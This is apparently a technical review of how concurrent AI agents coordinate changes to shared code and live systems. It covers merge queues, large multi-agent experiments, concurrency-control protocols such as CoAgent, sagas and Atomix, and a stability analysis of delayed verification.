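How often these failures occur depends heavily on which changes are tested. In tasks built around real helper functions from the web framework Django, a script altered a function while GPT-5.5 wrote code that used it. Combining the changes caused new failures in 105 of 108 runs. Such a failure occurred in only one of 834 runs with pairs of tasks from real, reviewed pull requests. Neither figure is an estimate of the failure rate for agents at work today, because the researchers designed the Django tasks to clash, and review may already have made the real changes compatible.

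A short message describing the other change rescued 82% of the runs on the Django tasks. This is encouraging, but the message described a finished change completely and accurately, while agents working at the same time can often describe only what they plan to do.

An agent that repairs a failed merge also needs a description of what the code is supposed to do. In an example from *The Specification Gap* (2026), one agent stored a set of student records as a list and the other stored it as a dictionary. When a merging agent received the full specification, its code passed 30 of 31 tests. When it received only a report of the conflicts, its code passed 2. This is a single case, but sending the original specification along with the conflict report takes almost no extra effort.

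### A queue that admits one change at a time

Suppose A's cache and B's bulk update are both ready, and the orchestrator tests each against the current main version. Both pass, and the fault appears only after it has merged both. A merge queue avoids this by testing every change together with all the changes admitted before it:

1. The queue takes the next change and merges it into a temporary copy of the latest main version.
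2. It runs the tests for the whole project on that copy.
3. If they pass, the copy becomes the main version.
4. If they fail, the queue returns the change to its agent with the test results, and the main version stays as it was.

The queue catches only the errors its tests check for. It would catch the wrong price if a test looked up a price, updated it in bulk and looked it up again. Agents tend to test what they have just written and miss its effect on other features. In one of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, the main agent was building a compiler and added a check that rejected any string followed by a line break, a pattern found in every line that imports another file. The agent then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs, and every import stayed broken. Tests at merge time should therefore include inputs that the agent did not choose.

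A queue can also become a bottleneck. If the tests take ten minutes, the queue admits at most six changes an hour. Twenty agents that each finish one change an hour would add 14 changes to the backlog every hour.

Testing changes in batches is faster on average. If each change has an independent 5% chance of failing, a batch of five passes 77% of the time. The queue tests the five separately only if the batch fails. A batch therefore takes about 21 minutes on average instead of 50, which raises the capacity to 14 changes an hour. The team of 20 would still need faster tests or fewer agents. The queue can also run the most informative checks first. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a repository's lineage helps in choosing those checks.

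More review can be worth the delay. Geng and Neubig compared two teams on eight of the Commit0-Lite libraries, one whose manager reviewed all work before merging it and one told to save time. The reviewed code passed 60.2% of the tests and the faster team's code passed 54.0%, but the review almost doubled the running time.

### Eighty agents build a game

Anthropic tested how merging works in much larger teams by asking groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group had a forum and a shared repository. Every run lasted 12 hours.

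The share of pull requests merged by the end fell as the groups grew, and it fell steeply with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

Newer models merged most of their work, but some did so by hardly working together. To detect this, Anthropic calculated a code-sharing score. For each file an agent worked on, it took the proportion written by other agents, then averaged these proportions, giving more weight to files that the agent had mostly written itself. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, for example, would score

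(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18

The typical Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview agent kept nearly all of each file to itself, so there was little shared code that could conflict. In effect, these agents adopted file ownership without being told to. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents both shared a relatively large amount of code and merged most of it.

An operator who tracks only the merge rate could therefore mistake a group of isolated agents for a cooperative one. Neither number measures the product's quality. The games were bad in every version; they did not run at human speed, and their interfaces were impossible to understand.

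Anthropic also varied the instructions. Some groups had prescribed roles, such as programmers, artistic directors and play testers. In others, one agent was chief executive and assigned tasks to the rest. Neither arrangement made much difference compared with telling the agents to form teams, so setting up a hierarchy in the prompt does not replace dividing the code well.

Identical agents can collide by giving their Git branches, which are separate lines of changes, the same name. In an early version of the experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch called `mvp-game-loop`. The orchestrator can prevent this by assigning branch names itself or starting the agents one after another.

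### Sixteen agents build a compiler

Work is easiest to divide when it has many parts that a program can check separately. In a formal proof, for example, a proof checker can verify each intermediate result once the team has fixed its exact statement. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that used general tools and a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

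The C compiler that Carlini built with 16 agents also began as work of this kind, since the agents had hundreds of separate tests to pass. No manager assigned the tasks. Each agent worked on its own copy of the repository and claimed tasks as follows:

1. The agent writes a small text file named after the task, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder called `current_tasks`.
2. If another agent has already claimed that task, Git's synchronisation forces the newcomer to choose a different one.
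3. After finishing, the agent merges the others' changes into its copy, sends its own changes to the shared repository and deletes the claim.

Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on getting a different small open-source program to compile.

The claims stopped helping when the agents began compiling the Linux kernel. This was one huge task that exposed only one bug at a time, so all 16 agents overwrote one another's fixes.

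Carlini split the work again using GCC, a compiler known to handle the kernel correctly. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the randomly chosen files were not the source of the problem. If it failed, the program could recompile some of those files with GCC and test again to narrow down the bug's location. Agents could then work on different files and fix different bugs at the same time.

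This way of dividing a task requires a trusted version of the whole. Teams that replace an existing system usually have one, since they can run the old system with only a few new modules at a time. The method can miss failures that occur only when certain parts are combined. Some pairs of kernel files failed together even though each worked when GCC compiled the other, and the agents had to run a separate search for these pairs.

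Near the end of the project, new features frequently broke old ones. Carlini then added automatic tests and stricter rules to stop new commits from breaking working code. The project took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The finished compiler had about 100,000 lines and could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, but later attempts to improve it still often broke working features.

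## Controlling simultaneous changes to a live system

Agents can edit separate copies of code, but a running server cluster, a production database or a payment service exists only once, and a change to it usually takes effect immediately. When several agents work on such a system, the orchestrator has to decide the order of their changes and what to do about work that relied on a value another agent has since changed.

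### A canary release with the wrong image

In the CoAgent paper, Lyu and colleagues trace a failure on a live test cluster run by Kubernetes, a program that manages other programs across a group of machines. Each service has a deployment, which specifies the image (the packaged program) and how many copies of it to run. A faulty update has put the wrong image on three services, including one called `geo`. Agent A has to find and repair every affected deployment. Agent B has to prepare a canary release of `geo`, a second deployment that uses the same image and will later take a small share of live traffic.

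| Time | Action | What the agent concludes |
|---|---|---|
| before 4.5 s | A lists all deployments | three need repair |
| 4.5 s | B reads the image of `geo` | this is the image to copy |
| 6.1 s | B creates `geo-canary` with that image | the canary matches `geo` |
| 8.2 s | A repairs the three deployments on its list | the incident is over |

Both agents report success, but the canary has the faulty image. A's closing check lists `geo-canary`, but A decides it is outside the incident. No alarm goes off because the canary runs no copies until its release, when live traffic would reach the faulty program.

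Taking turns would have prevented the conflict in either order. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired image, and if B had gone first, A would have found and repaired all four faulty deployments. Giving each agent its own items to change would not have helped, because the conflict came from what the agents read. Their changes were already separate, since A changed only existing deployments and B only created a new one.

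### Serializability and the precedence graph

Formally, a run is serializable if a single serial order of the agents' actions would give every read the same value and leave every item in the same final state. The canary run meets neither condition.

The arrows that database engineers draw between agents to check a log form a precedence graph. An arrow leads from agent P to agent Q in three cases:

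- Q reads a value that P wrote.
- Q overwrites a value that P wrote.
- Q changes something that P has already read.

An arrow from P to Q means that P must come before Q in any matching serial order. If the arrows form no loop, engineers call the run conflict-serializable, a slightly stricter standard than serializable.

In the canary run, B read the image of `geo` and A then changed it, so B must come before A. But A listed all deployments and B then added one, so A must also come before B. These requirements form a loop, so neither agent can be placed first.

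The second arrow appears only if the log records A's listing as a read of everything that could match, including deployments that don't exist yet. Mraz and colleagues suggest treating agents' searches this way.

### Locking

Two-phase locking prevents loops by making agents wait:

1. Before reading an item, an agent takes a shared lock on it. Several agents can hold shared locks on the same item.
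2. Before changing an item, the agent takes an exclusive lock, which it can get only if no other agent holds a lock on that item.
3. If the lock is not available, the agent waits.
4. The agent keeps its locks until it has finished its whole task, then releases them all.

Nobody else can change what an agent has read until that agent finishes. Every arrow therefore leads from an agent that finishes sooner to one that finishes later, so no loop can form.

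A database transaction typically holds its locks for milliseconds, but an agent would hold them for minutes. Agents also tend to read widely when they start, for example by searching a whole repository or listing everything on a cluster, so they would lock many items that they never change.

When Lyu and colleagues repeated the canary case with locking, this broad reading caused a deadlock after about 16 seconds. B could not add a deployment because A had locked the whole list, and A could not repair `geo` because B had locked the `geo` image. A deadlock detector then aborted B, which had to start over after A finished. The run took 53.1 seconds, slightly longer than the 50.2 seconds the two agents took when run one after the other.

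If an agent holds a lock only during each tool call, other agents don't have to wait while it thinks, but they can change the data between its read and its write. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, tested this with four simulated agents that tried to cancel and modify the same customer orders. There were 4.91 conflicts per run with these locks and 4.97 without any control.

### Optimistic control

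Optimistic concurrency control lets agents work without waiting and checks for conflicts at the end:

1. The runtime (the software that executes the agents' tool calls) records everything an agent reads.
2. It keeps the agent's changes in a private buffer.
3. When the agent finishes, the runtime checks whether another agent has changed anything on the record.
4. If not, the runtime publishes all the changes together. Otherwise, it discards them and restarts the agent.

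This works well when conflicts are rare and restarting wastes little work. Suppose again that other agents change something this agent relies on once every ten minutes on average. An attempt that lasts *T* minutes then succeeds with probability e^(−*T*/10), so the agent needs e^(*T*/10) attempts on average. That is 2.2 attempts for an eight-minute task and 20 for a half-hour one.

In the canary case, agent B began by surveying the cluster, including everything agent A was about to repair. A finished first, and the runtime discarded about 32 seconds of B's work. The run took 63.7 seconds.

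An agent debugging a live cluster has to see the effect of one change before it can choose the next, but changes held in a private buffer do not affect the cluster. Locking also causes a problem when a deadlock forces an agent to abort, because the agent's changes have already reached the live system and somebody has to undo them.

The overhead is not always this high. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) compared an optimistic method, locking and no control in 900 sessions each with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The optimistic method had no clear effect on token use in comparisons between sessions, although a paired analysis found an increase of about 8% on one workload. Locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude.

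Part of the difference probably comes from the size of the unit of work. Khan models an operation as one round of reading, generating and writing, so a conflict wastes only that round, whereas Lyu and colleagues restart the whole task. Short units also make each check easier to pass, but they protect less because an agent may carry a value from one round into the next without reading it again. Yang and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which small transactions conflict less but add overhead, while large ones take a lot of work to roll back.

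### Why notifying every agent may never end

Unlike a database transaction, an agent can often judge whether a conflict matters. If an agent has read a log file and another agent then adds a line to it, the first agent's plan may not depend on that line. If A repairs the image of `geo`, B only has to correct the canary's image and can keep everything else. CoAgent therefore notifies agents of relevant changes and leaves the repair to them.

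The obvious design is to notify every agent that has read an item whenever another agent changes it. Lyu and colleagues show with a small example why this fails. One agent has to set *x* to half of *y*, and the other has to set *y* to half of *x*. If both numbers start at 16 and the agents act at the same time, the values develop as follows:

| Step | *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 | 16 |
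| Both agents write | 8 | 8 |
| Both receive a notice and correct their value | 4 | 4 |
| Both receive another notice and correct again | 2 | 2 |

Each correction makes the other agent's value out of date, so the halving never stops, which is a livelock. If one agent had finished before the other started, in either order, the process would have ended after two writes, with *x* = 8 and *y* = 4 or with *x* = 4 and *y* = 8.

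CoAgent breaks the cycle by fixing the agents' order at launch and sending notices only from earlier agents to later ones. Suppose the agent that sets *x* comes first. It sets *x* to 8 and receives no notice about *y*. The other agent has already set *y* to 8, based on the old value of *x*, but now receives a notice and changes *y* to 4. Both agents then stop, with the same result as if they had run one after the other in that order.

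The same reasoning works for any number of agents. The first agent receives no notices, so it finishes if it would have finished alone. Once it finishes, nothing can disturb the second agent, and once the second finishes, nothing can disturb the third, and so on.

### CoAgent's protocol

In the following steps, "earlier" and "later" refer to the order fixed at launch, not to the clock:

1. The framework places the agents in an order, and the final result must match a serial run in that order.
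2. Every tool call passes through a program that knows the call's footprint, which whoever creates the tool has to declare.
3. An agent's reads are filtered. They show its own changes and those of earlier agents, but hide those of later agents. If the second agent in the halving example changes *y* before the first has read it, the first still reads 16.
4. Writes take effect on the live system immediately, and the program records them in each item's history.
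5. If an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has read, the later agent receives a notice with the new value before its next step. It can keep, correct or withdraw its work.
6. The run ends when all agents have finished and dealt with their notices. Until then, a notice can reopen the work of an agent that had finished.

A filtered read is easy if the program has saved older versions of a file. If it cannot copy something, such as the list of running containers, it can record the listing command's output after each change. If it can do neither, as with an arbitrary database query, it undoes the later agents' changes, runs the query on the live system, and notifies those agents so they can decide whether to repeat their changes.

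Writes can also arrive in the wrong order. Suppose a counter stands at 10, and the earlier agent has to double it before the later agent adds 5, so the correct result is 25. If the later agent acts first, the counter goes to 15, and doubling it would give 30. The program instead undoes the addition, doubles 10 to 20 and adds the 5 again.

If the later agent had instead set the counter to 5, that would replace any earlier value. The program would record the doubling in the history but leave the live counter at 5. Lyu and colleagues call setting a value this way a blind write, and distinguish it from a read-modify-write, such as the addition, whose result depends on the previous value.

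### Undo steps and irreversible actions

An undo step often needs information that the action itself destroys. Nobody can restore a deleted database from the delete command alone. CoAgent therefore requires every reversible write tool to have three parts:

1. The preparation saves what the undo step will need, such as a copy of the database.
2. The execution makes the change.
3. The reversal is a script that restores the previous state, which the program can run at any time until the agent's work becomes final.

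Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, cannot be undone. CoAgent blocks them until the work of every agent earlier in the order is final, then notifies the waiting agent that it may proceed. The first agent never waits, but the last may have to wait for the slowest of the others. If the order doesn't affect the result, an operator can reduce this delay by putting agents that take irreversible actions near the front.

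In the canary case, A came before B. When A repaired `geo`, B received a notice, checked the image again and corrected the canary with one command, keeping the deployment, its label and its routing entry. B finished the correction 6.4 seconds after A's change, and the whole run took 32.8 seconds. In the opposite order, A would have received a notice about the new deployment, because A had listed all the deployments.

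Undoing or correcting a change does not reverse the effects it has already had. The canary held the faulty image for several seconds, which did no harm because the canary was running no copies. If it had been serving users, some would have reached the faulty program before B corrected it.

### How the methods compared

Lyu and colleagues tested ten pairs of clashing tasks. They took one task in each pair from an existing benchmark and wrote the other to clash with it. Five came from WorkBench, which simulates office work, and five from AIOpsLab, a Microsoft benchmark of faults on live clusters. They ran every pair ten times under each method, using the low-cost model DeepSeek V4 Flash. A trial counted as correct if it met the conditions expected from running the two tasks one after the other, in either order. It counted as a failure if the method aborted the same agent five times in a row.

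| Method | Speed relative to serial | Tokens relative to serial | Deadlocks or aborts per trial | Time in the canary case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 1 | 1 | none | 50.2 s |
| No coordination | about 1.5 | about 1 | none | 31.8 s, wrong result |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 | higher | 0.81 deadlocks | 53.1 s |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 aborts | 63.7 s |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 1.15 | none | 32.8 s |

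Only 13% of the uncoordinated trials were correct. Locking and optimistic control raised this sharply, but their runs were barely faster than serial runs, or even slower. CoAgent stayed within 5% of serial correctness and kept most of the speedup from concurrency. Even without coordination, two agents were less than twice as fast as one, because a pair takes as long as its slower task.

The pairs were designed to clash, so the table shows how the methods perform under heavy contention, not on ordinary work. If conflicts were rare, optimistic control would seldom restart an agent and locks would seldom cause a deadlock. The description of the optimistic method is also inconsistent. In the setup, it aborts an agent at the first conflict, but in the canary case B worked to the end before being aborted, which wasted more time.

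### What CoAgent's guarantee depends on

The proof that CoAgent's results are serializable relies on three assumptions, each of which can fail in practice: each agent would succeed alone, agents act only through tools with correct footprints, and an agent repairs its work correctly after a notice.

The agents misjudged whether a notice mattered to their task in five of the 100 trials. If the trials are independent, the true rate could be from about 2% to 11%. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better, but they did not test this in the contended runs. They also tested only two agents at a time. An agent in a larger team may receive many more notices and so have more chances to misjudge one.

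A missing entry in a footprint is harder to detect. If a tool restarts a service but declares only the configuration file it changes, agents that rely on the service are not notified of the restart. Agents are also not notified when people or programs change the cluster without going through CoAgent.

Declaring footprints by hand would take a lot of work, since AIOpsLab agents normally use a free command line. CoAgent gives the job to a separate agent with read-only access to the system, which writes tools on request, along with their footprints and undo scripts. Over 71 tasks, it built 25 tools, half of them within the first 13 tasks. Agents with these tools solved 63 tasks and took 20% less time than agents with a plain command line, which solved 45. The improvement came from the tools, not from concurrency control, and it does not show that the declared footprints were complete.

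### Checking the condition instead of the version

CoAgent asks a model whether a change matters, but for some actions a database can decide this with less computation. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that wants to promote a data snapshot after it has passed validation. Before the agent acts, an audit program adds a note to the record and raises its version from 17 to 18. A version check blocks the promotion, although the snapshot is still valid. A conditional write instead tells the database to promote the snapshot only if its validation still stands and nobody has promoted it yet. The database tests the condition and makes the change in one step, so no other change can happen in between.

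In 1,600 scripted trials of 16 infrastructure operations on a PostgreSQL database, another program made a harmless change just before the operation. A check on the record's version blocked 80% of these operations, a check for any change anywhere in the system blocked all of them, and the conditional write blocked none. All three prevented every unsafe write that their conditions covered, but the conditional write missed all five hazards added later that the conditions did not cover.

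They also found that the runtime, rather than the model, should keep the version number. When the check used the number in the model's request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because models sometimes wrote a different number from the one they had seen. If that number matched the new version, the check passed even though the model had seen an older one. When the check used the runtime's record, there were no unsafe writes.

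*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes STORM, a system that applies version checks to coding agents sharing one folder. STORM rejects a write if any file the agent has read has since changed, much as S-Bus does for named pieces of state. The agent then receives the file's current content, the differences from the version it read, and a list of other outdated files. STORM also briefly reserves the file for that agent so that two agents cannot keep invalidating each other's edits.

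On the Commit0-Lite benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4.6, STORM averaged 82.5%, compared with 63.8% for agents in separate worktrees and 66.4% for a single agent. Besides checking versions, STORM instructs agents to mark each edit with a comment giving their name and purpose. Without these comments, its score fell to 70.9%, so version checks may explain less than half of its lead over worktrees. With two other models, a single agent had a higher average than STORM, although STORM passed more tests in total.

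STORM cannot block changes that agents make through shell commands. It also rejects edits to different functions in the same file, so a file that everyone needs becomes a bottleneck. Checking each function separately would cause fewer false alarms but require more detailed records.

### Compensation and held-back actions

Some tasks consist of several steps on different services, such as a flight, a hotel and a train. No single database can undo all three. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, use a saga, a pattern from 1987 that pairs each step *T*ᵢ with a compensating action *C*ᵢ. If step *T*ⱼ fails, the system runs

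*C*ⱼ₋₁, *C*ⱼ₋₂, …, *C*₁

and so cancels the completed steps in reverse order. If the train booking fails, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. SagaLLM also records which steps depend on which, so it can replan only the affected part of the trip.

A saga undoes completed steps after a failure, but it does not stop concurrent agents from acting on each other's unfinished work. If another agent finds the hotel full and books elsewhere, cancelling the first booking later does not reverse that choice. Yang and colleagues list SagaLLM as evidence that concurrency control improves results. However, its tests concern planning problems, such as a family dinner with a delayed flight, where a model dropped the requirement that somebody watch the oven. The tests show that it helps to store constraints outside the model's context, but they do not show that controlling simultaneous writes improves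 results.

Compensation also comes too late for an email. Atomix, the system that Mohammadi and colleagues built, combines it with a gate for irreversible actions:

1. The orchestrator groups the tool calls that must succeed or fail together into a transaction and gives it a place in a common order.
2. Reversible actions, such as hotel reservations, run immediately. The system holds back emails and other irreversible actions.
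3. When all the calls have returned, the orchestrator seals the transaction, and nobody can add another read or action.
4. The transaction becomes final only when no earlier work on the same items can still arrive. Atomix then sends the emails.
5. If a step fails or a value the agent read has changed, Atomix discards the held-back actions and compensates for the others.

In 500 trials where an email should not have gone out, Atomix sent none. A saga without a gate sent 400, and a system that replayed work from saved checkpoints sent 200. All three sent the emails in another 500 trials where sending was correct. Atomix's gate depends on correct labelling. When the researchers deliberately labelled the email as reversible, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails went out.

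Atomix did not clearly outperform simpler methods in every test. In a test that combined conflicts between agents with faults in 10% of tool calls, 84% of its runs ended cleanly, compared with 82% for optimistic control and 81% for a lock around the whole workflow. The lock made agents wait only about 0.1 seconds because the simulated planning pauses were short. Real agents think for longer, so such a lock would make other agents wait longer.

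*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach. It makes reversible changes in a hidden copy of the state and keeps outgoing actions in an outbox until it has checked the whole task.

### Keeping agents up to date at lower cost

Notices also use tokens, especially if the orchestrator sends every agent the full text of each shared document. Sending an 8,192-token document to five agents at each of 50 steps uses 2,048,000 tokens. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) adapts a method that keeps processor caches consistent. When an agent changes a document, the others receive only a short message that their copies are out of date, and they fetch the new version if they need it. Only one agent at a time may change a document, and no agent may rely on an outdated copy for more than a set number of steps.

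If *n* agents work for *S* steps and the document changes *W* times, Parakhin derives a minimum saving of

1 − (*n* + *W*) / *S*

With four agents and 40 steps, this gives savings of 85% for two changes and 40% for 20. The simulated savings were 95% and 84%, but nobody has measured them here with working language-model agents. The method saves little if the orchestrator puts the full document into every prompt.

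Keeping each document up to date does not make a run serializable. In the canary case, B would have created the canary before learning that its copy of the image was out of date. Something would still have to make B correct the canary.

### Choosing a method

Running agents one after another, the natural baseline, was the most reliable method in the tests by Lyu and colleagues, and it used the fewest tokens of the methods that produced correct results. Running two agents in parallel can save at most the running time of the shorter task, which was about 18 seconds in the canary case. That saving may not justify creating footprints and undo scripts. Concurrency is easier to justify with more agents or longer tasks.

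A middle course is to fix the order of only those tasks that conflict. Mraz and colleagues tested this on a change to Django. A parallel plan that followed only the planned task order cut the running time by about 40% but produced conflicts. They gave the failed plan back to the planning model, which identified the missing dependencies. The corrected plan worked and was 1.23 times as fast as running everything in sequence. Because the plan first has to fail somewhere harmless, this approach suits work that follows a similar pattern each time.

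The choice also depends on what the external system offers. Mraz and colleagues recommend that such systems accept an identifier for each task and be able to undo everything done under it, keep writes provisional until they are confirmed, and support conditional writes. The systems should also indicate which operations are reversible and provide private copies that take few resources to create. An operator can check a service against this list before letting several agents change it.

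The methods in the table can be combined, for example by using conditional writes for most actions and a gate for payments.

| Situation | Suitable method | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| The state is easy to copy and merge | separate copies with tests after merging | agents learn of conflicts late |
| Nobody can list what the tools read and change | one agent at a time | no time saved |
| Known tasks recur and only some conflict | parallel plan that orders the conflicting tasks | unlisted dependencies |
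| Units of work are short and conflicts are rare | optimistic control with version checks | restarts and false alarms |
| An action depends on a few facts in one database record | conditional write | conditions that nobody wrote down |
| An agent needs one item briefly and can name it in advance | lock from the read to the write | waiting and deadlocks |
| Tasks are long, conflicts are common and changes are reversible | fixed order with notices and undo steps, as in CoAgent | misjudged notices and wrong footprints |
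| A task has several steps on different services | saga | other agents may act on steps that are later cancelled |
| The action is irreversible | gate that waits for earlier work, as in CoAgent or Atomix | delay and wrong labels |

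## Why agents that correct each other can fail to settle

Version checks and locks determine what happens when two changes collide, but they do not stop agents from making more changes. Each correction can give another agent something new to correct, as with the two agents that kept halving *x* and *y*. Whether such a loop dies down depends mainly on loop gain and loop delay. Loop gain is the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks in one trip round the loop. Loop delay is the time between an action and its effect becoming visible to the agents that react to it.

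### How a late correction overshoots

Suppose a service needs 20 servers and has 28. Every minute, a monitoring agent reports the difference from 20, and a scaling agent removes or adds that many servers. If the report is current, the scaling agent removes eight servers and the service has the 20 it needs. But if the report is a minute old, it still shows a surplus of eight after the first correction, so the scaling agent removes another eight.

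| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current report | 28 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| One minute old | 28 | 20 | 12 | 12 | 20 | 28 | 28 | 20 | 12 |
| Two minutes old | 28 | 20 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 | 52 |

With a one-minute delay, the number swings between 12 and 28 forever. With a two-minute delay, the swings grow, from 16 below the target to 32 above it. Three minutes after the table ends, the scaling agent would try to set the number below zero. The number fails to settle in both cases even though every report was accurate when the monitoring agent made it.

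An agent that remembers its own recent changes can account for them when it reads an old report. This is harder when several agents make changes, because each would have to know what the others have done since the report.

### Oscillation, runaway growth and livelock

The loop settles if each swing is smaller than the one before, meaning the loop gain is below 1. If the gain is exactly 1, the oscillation continues at the same size, and if it is above 1, the oscillation grows.

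Messages between agents can multiply out of control even without oscillation. If every message prompts two replies, one message leads to 1,024 new ones in the tenth round. If each message prompts 0.8 replies on average, the exchange ends after about five messages in total. The turf wars in Anthropic's migration experiment escalated in a similar way.

A loop gain of exactly 1 is unlikely to occur by chance, so steady swings in a real system often mean that growing swings are being held back by a limit, such as the maximum number of servers. Raising that limit would then make the swings larger.

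A livelock can also occur without oscillation. The builder and the cleaner go back and forth, but the halving agents never reverse direction. A service whose server count swings a little can still answer every request, so an oscillation is not always a livelock.

### A model of late verification

The same arithmetic can apply to agents that discuss a claim while a verifier checks it. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, a paper published in June and revised in September, represents each agent's belief as a single number. In every round, agents move towards their neighbours' beliefs, and the verifier pulls them towards the truth. But the verifier needs time to read a claim and find evidence, so it corrects the belief an agent held *d* rounds ago. Written out for agent *i*, the model is

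*e*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *e*ᵢ(*t*) − *η* Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ[*e*ᵢ(*t*) − *e*ⱼ(*t*)] − *ηκe*ᵢ(*t* − *d*) + *ηg*ᵢ

with these symbols:

- *e*ᵢ(*t*) is the agent's error in round *t*, its belief minus the truth.
- *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the influence between agents *i* and *j*, which is the same in both directions.
- *η* is the step size, which scales every movement in a round.
- *κ* is the strength of the verifier's pull, and *d* is its delay in rounds.
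- *g*ᵢ is a constant push away from the truth by faulty agents.

Some agents hold verified evidence and never leave the truth, so their error is always zero.

Itkin breaks the errors down into modes, which are patterns across the agents that keep their shape and only change in size. Leaving out the constant push, which affects where beliefs settle but not whether they do, each mode follows its own equation:

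*x*(*t* + 1) = *ax*(*t*) − *βx*(*t* − *d*), where *β* = *ηκ*

The number *a* is the share of the pattern that remains after the agents have moved towards their neighbours. For small enough steps, it lies between 0 and 1. In the slowest mode, all the free agents have nearly the same error, so their neighbours barely correct them. Here *a* is close to 1, and the verifier has to do almost all the work. Setting *a* to 1 gives

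*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *βx*(*t* − *d*)

This is also the equation for the servers, with *β* as the share of the reported surplus that the scaling agent removes.

### How strong a late correction can be

At the border between settling and growing, the error swings without changing size. The limit on *β* follows from looking for such a swing, *x*(*t*) = cos(*θt*), where *θ* is the angle it covers in one round:

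1. From one round to the next, the error falls by cos(*θt*) − cos(*θt* + *θ*), which equals 2 sin(*θ*/2) cos(*θt* + *θ*/2 − π/2).
2. According to the equation, it must fall by *β* cos(*θt* − *θd*).
3. The two waves match if they have the same height, so *β* = 2 sin(*θ*/2), and the same timing, so *θ*/2 − π/2 = −*θd*.
4. The timing condition gives *θ* = π/(2*d* + 1), and therefore *β* = 2 sin(π/(4*d* + 2)).

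Other angles also satisfy the timing condition, but they need a larger *β*, so the system reaches this limit first as the correction gets stronger. Itkin proves that the mode settles at every positive strength below this limit and stops settling once the strength reaches it.

| Delay in rounds | Limit on correction strength | Rounds per full swing at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 6 |
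| 2 | 0.62 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 14 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 18 |

The last column, 4*d* + 2, can help with diagnosis. If a value swings back and forth about every ten rounds, the operator should look for information that is about two rounds old.

Now take two verifiers, both two rounds late, that correct an initial error of 10 at different strengths:

| Round | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
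| Strength 0.3 | 10 | 4.0 | −1.1 | −2.6 | −1.6 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Strength 0.8 | 10 | −6.0 | −15.6 | 0.4 | 21.5 | 10.9 | −23.3 |

Both verifiers react to the original error for the first three rounds. The weaker one subtracts 3 each time, which takes the error to 7, 4 and 1, and overshoots only slightly after that. The stronger one subtracts 8 each time, which takes the error to −14 before the verifier first reacts to its own correction.

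When faulty agents keep adding error, a weak correction leaves more of it in place. In the slowest mode, beliefs settle where the correction balances the added error. If faulty agents add 1 to the error in every round, the remaining error is 3.3 at a correction strength of 0.3 and 1.7 at 0.6. Agents that have settled may therefore still be wrong, and a stronger correction reduces their error but brings the loop closer to its stability limit.

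Agents can also destabilise one another without a verifier if their messages arrive late. In Itkin's example, agents correct 20/27 (about 0.74) of their disagreement each round. If messages arrive promptly, the disagreement shrinks to about a quarter of its size every round. If messages are two rounds old, the correction exceeds the stability limit of 0.62, and the disagreement oscillates, with swings that grow by about 5% a round. When a verifier is equally late, its correction adds to the neighbours' correction, and the total has to stay below the same limit.

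### Tests of the model

Itkin first simulated ten agents, two of them fixed at the truth, with a verifier whose pull levels off for large errors. For delays of one, two and three rounds, lasting oscillation began between 0.98 and 1.02 times the predicted limit. The formula is therefore accurate for a verifier that isn't linear, at least in a simulation built on the same model.

A test with language models used eight questions with numerical answers. Three agents revised their estimates over 22 rounds, and a program that knew the correct value gave each one a suggestion. The program subtracted half of the agent's error, using either the current error or the one from five rounds earlier. This correction strength of 0.5 is well below the limit of 2 for immediate correction but above the limit of 0.28 for a five-round delay. The table shows how many of the 24 runs in each condition had an average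 estimate that was clearly above the correct value at one point and clearly below it at another.

| Model | Prompt correction | Five rounds late |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0% | 96% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 4% | 96% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0% | 58% |

In five of the six models, the estimates varied more with the delay than without it on all eight questions. For Qwen3.6-35B, their standard deviation was 4.8 times as large with the delay. The difference for Mistral-Nemo could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

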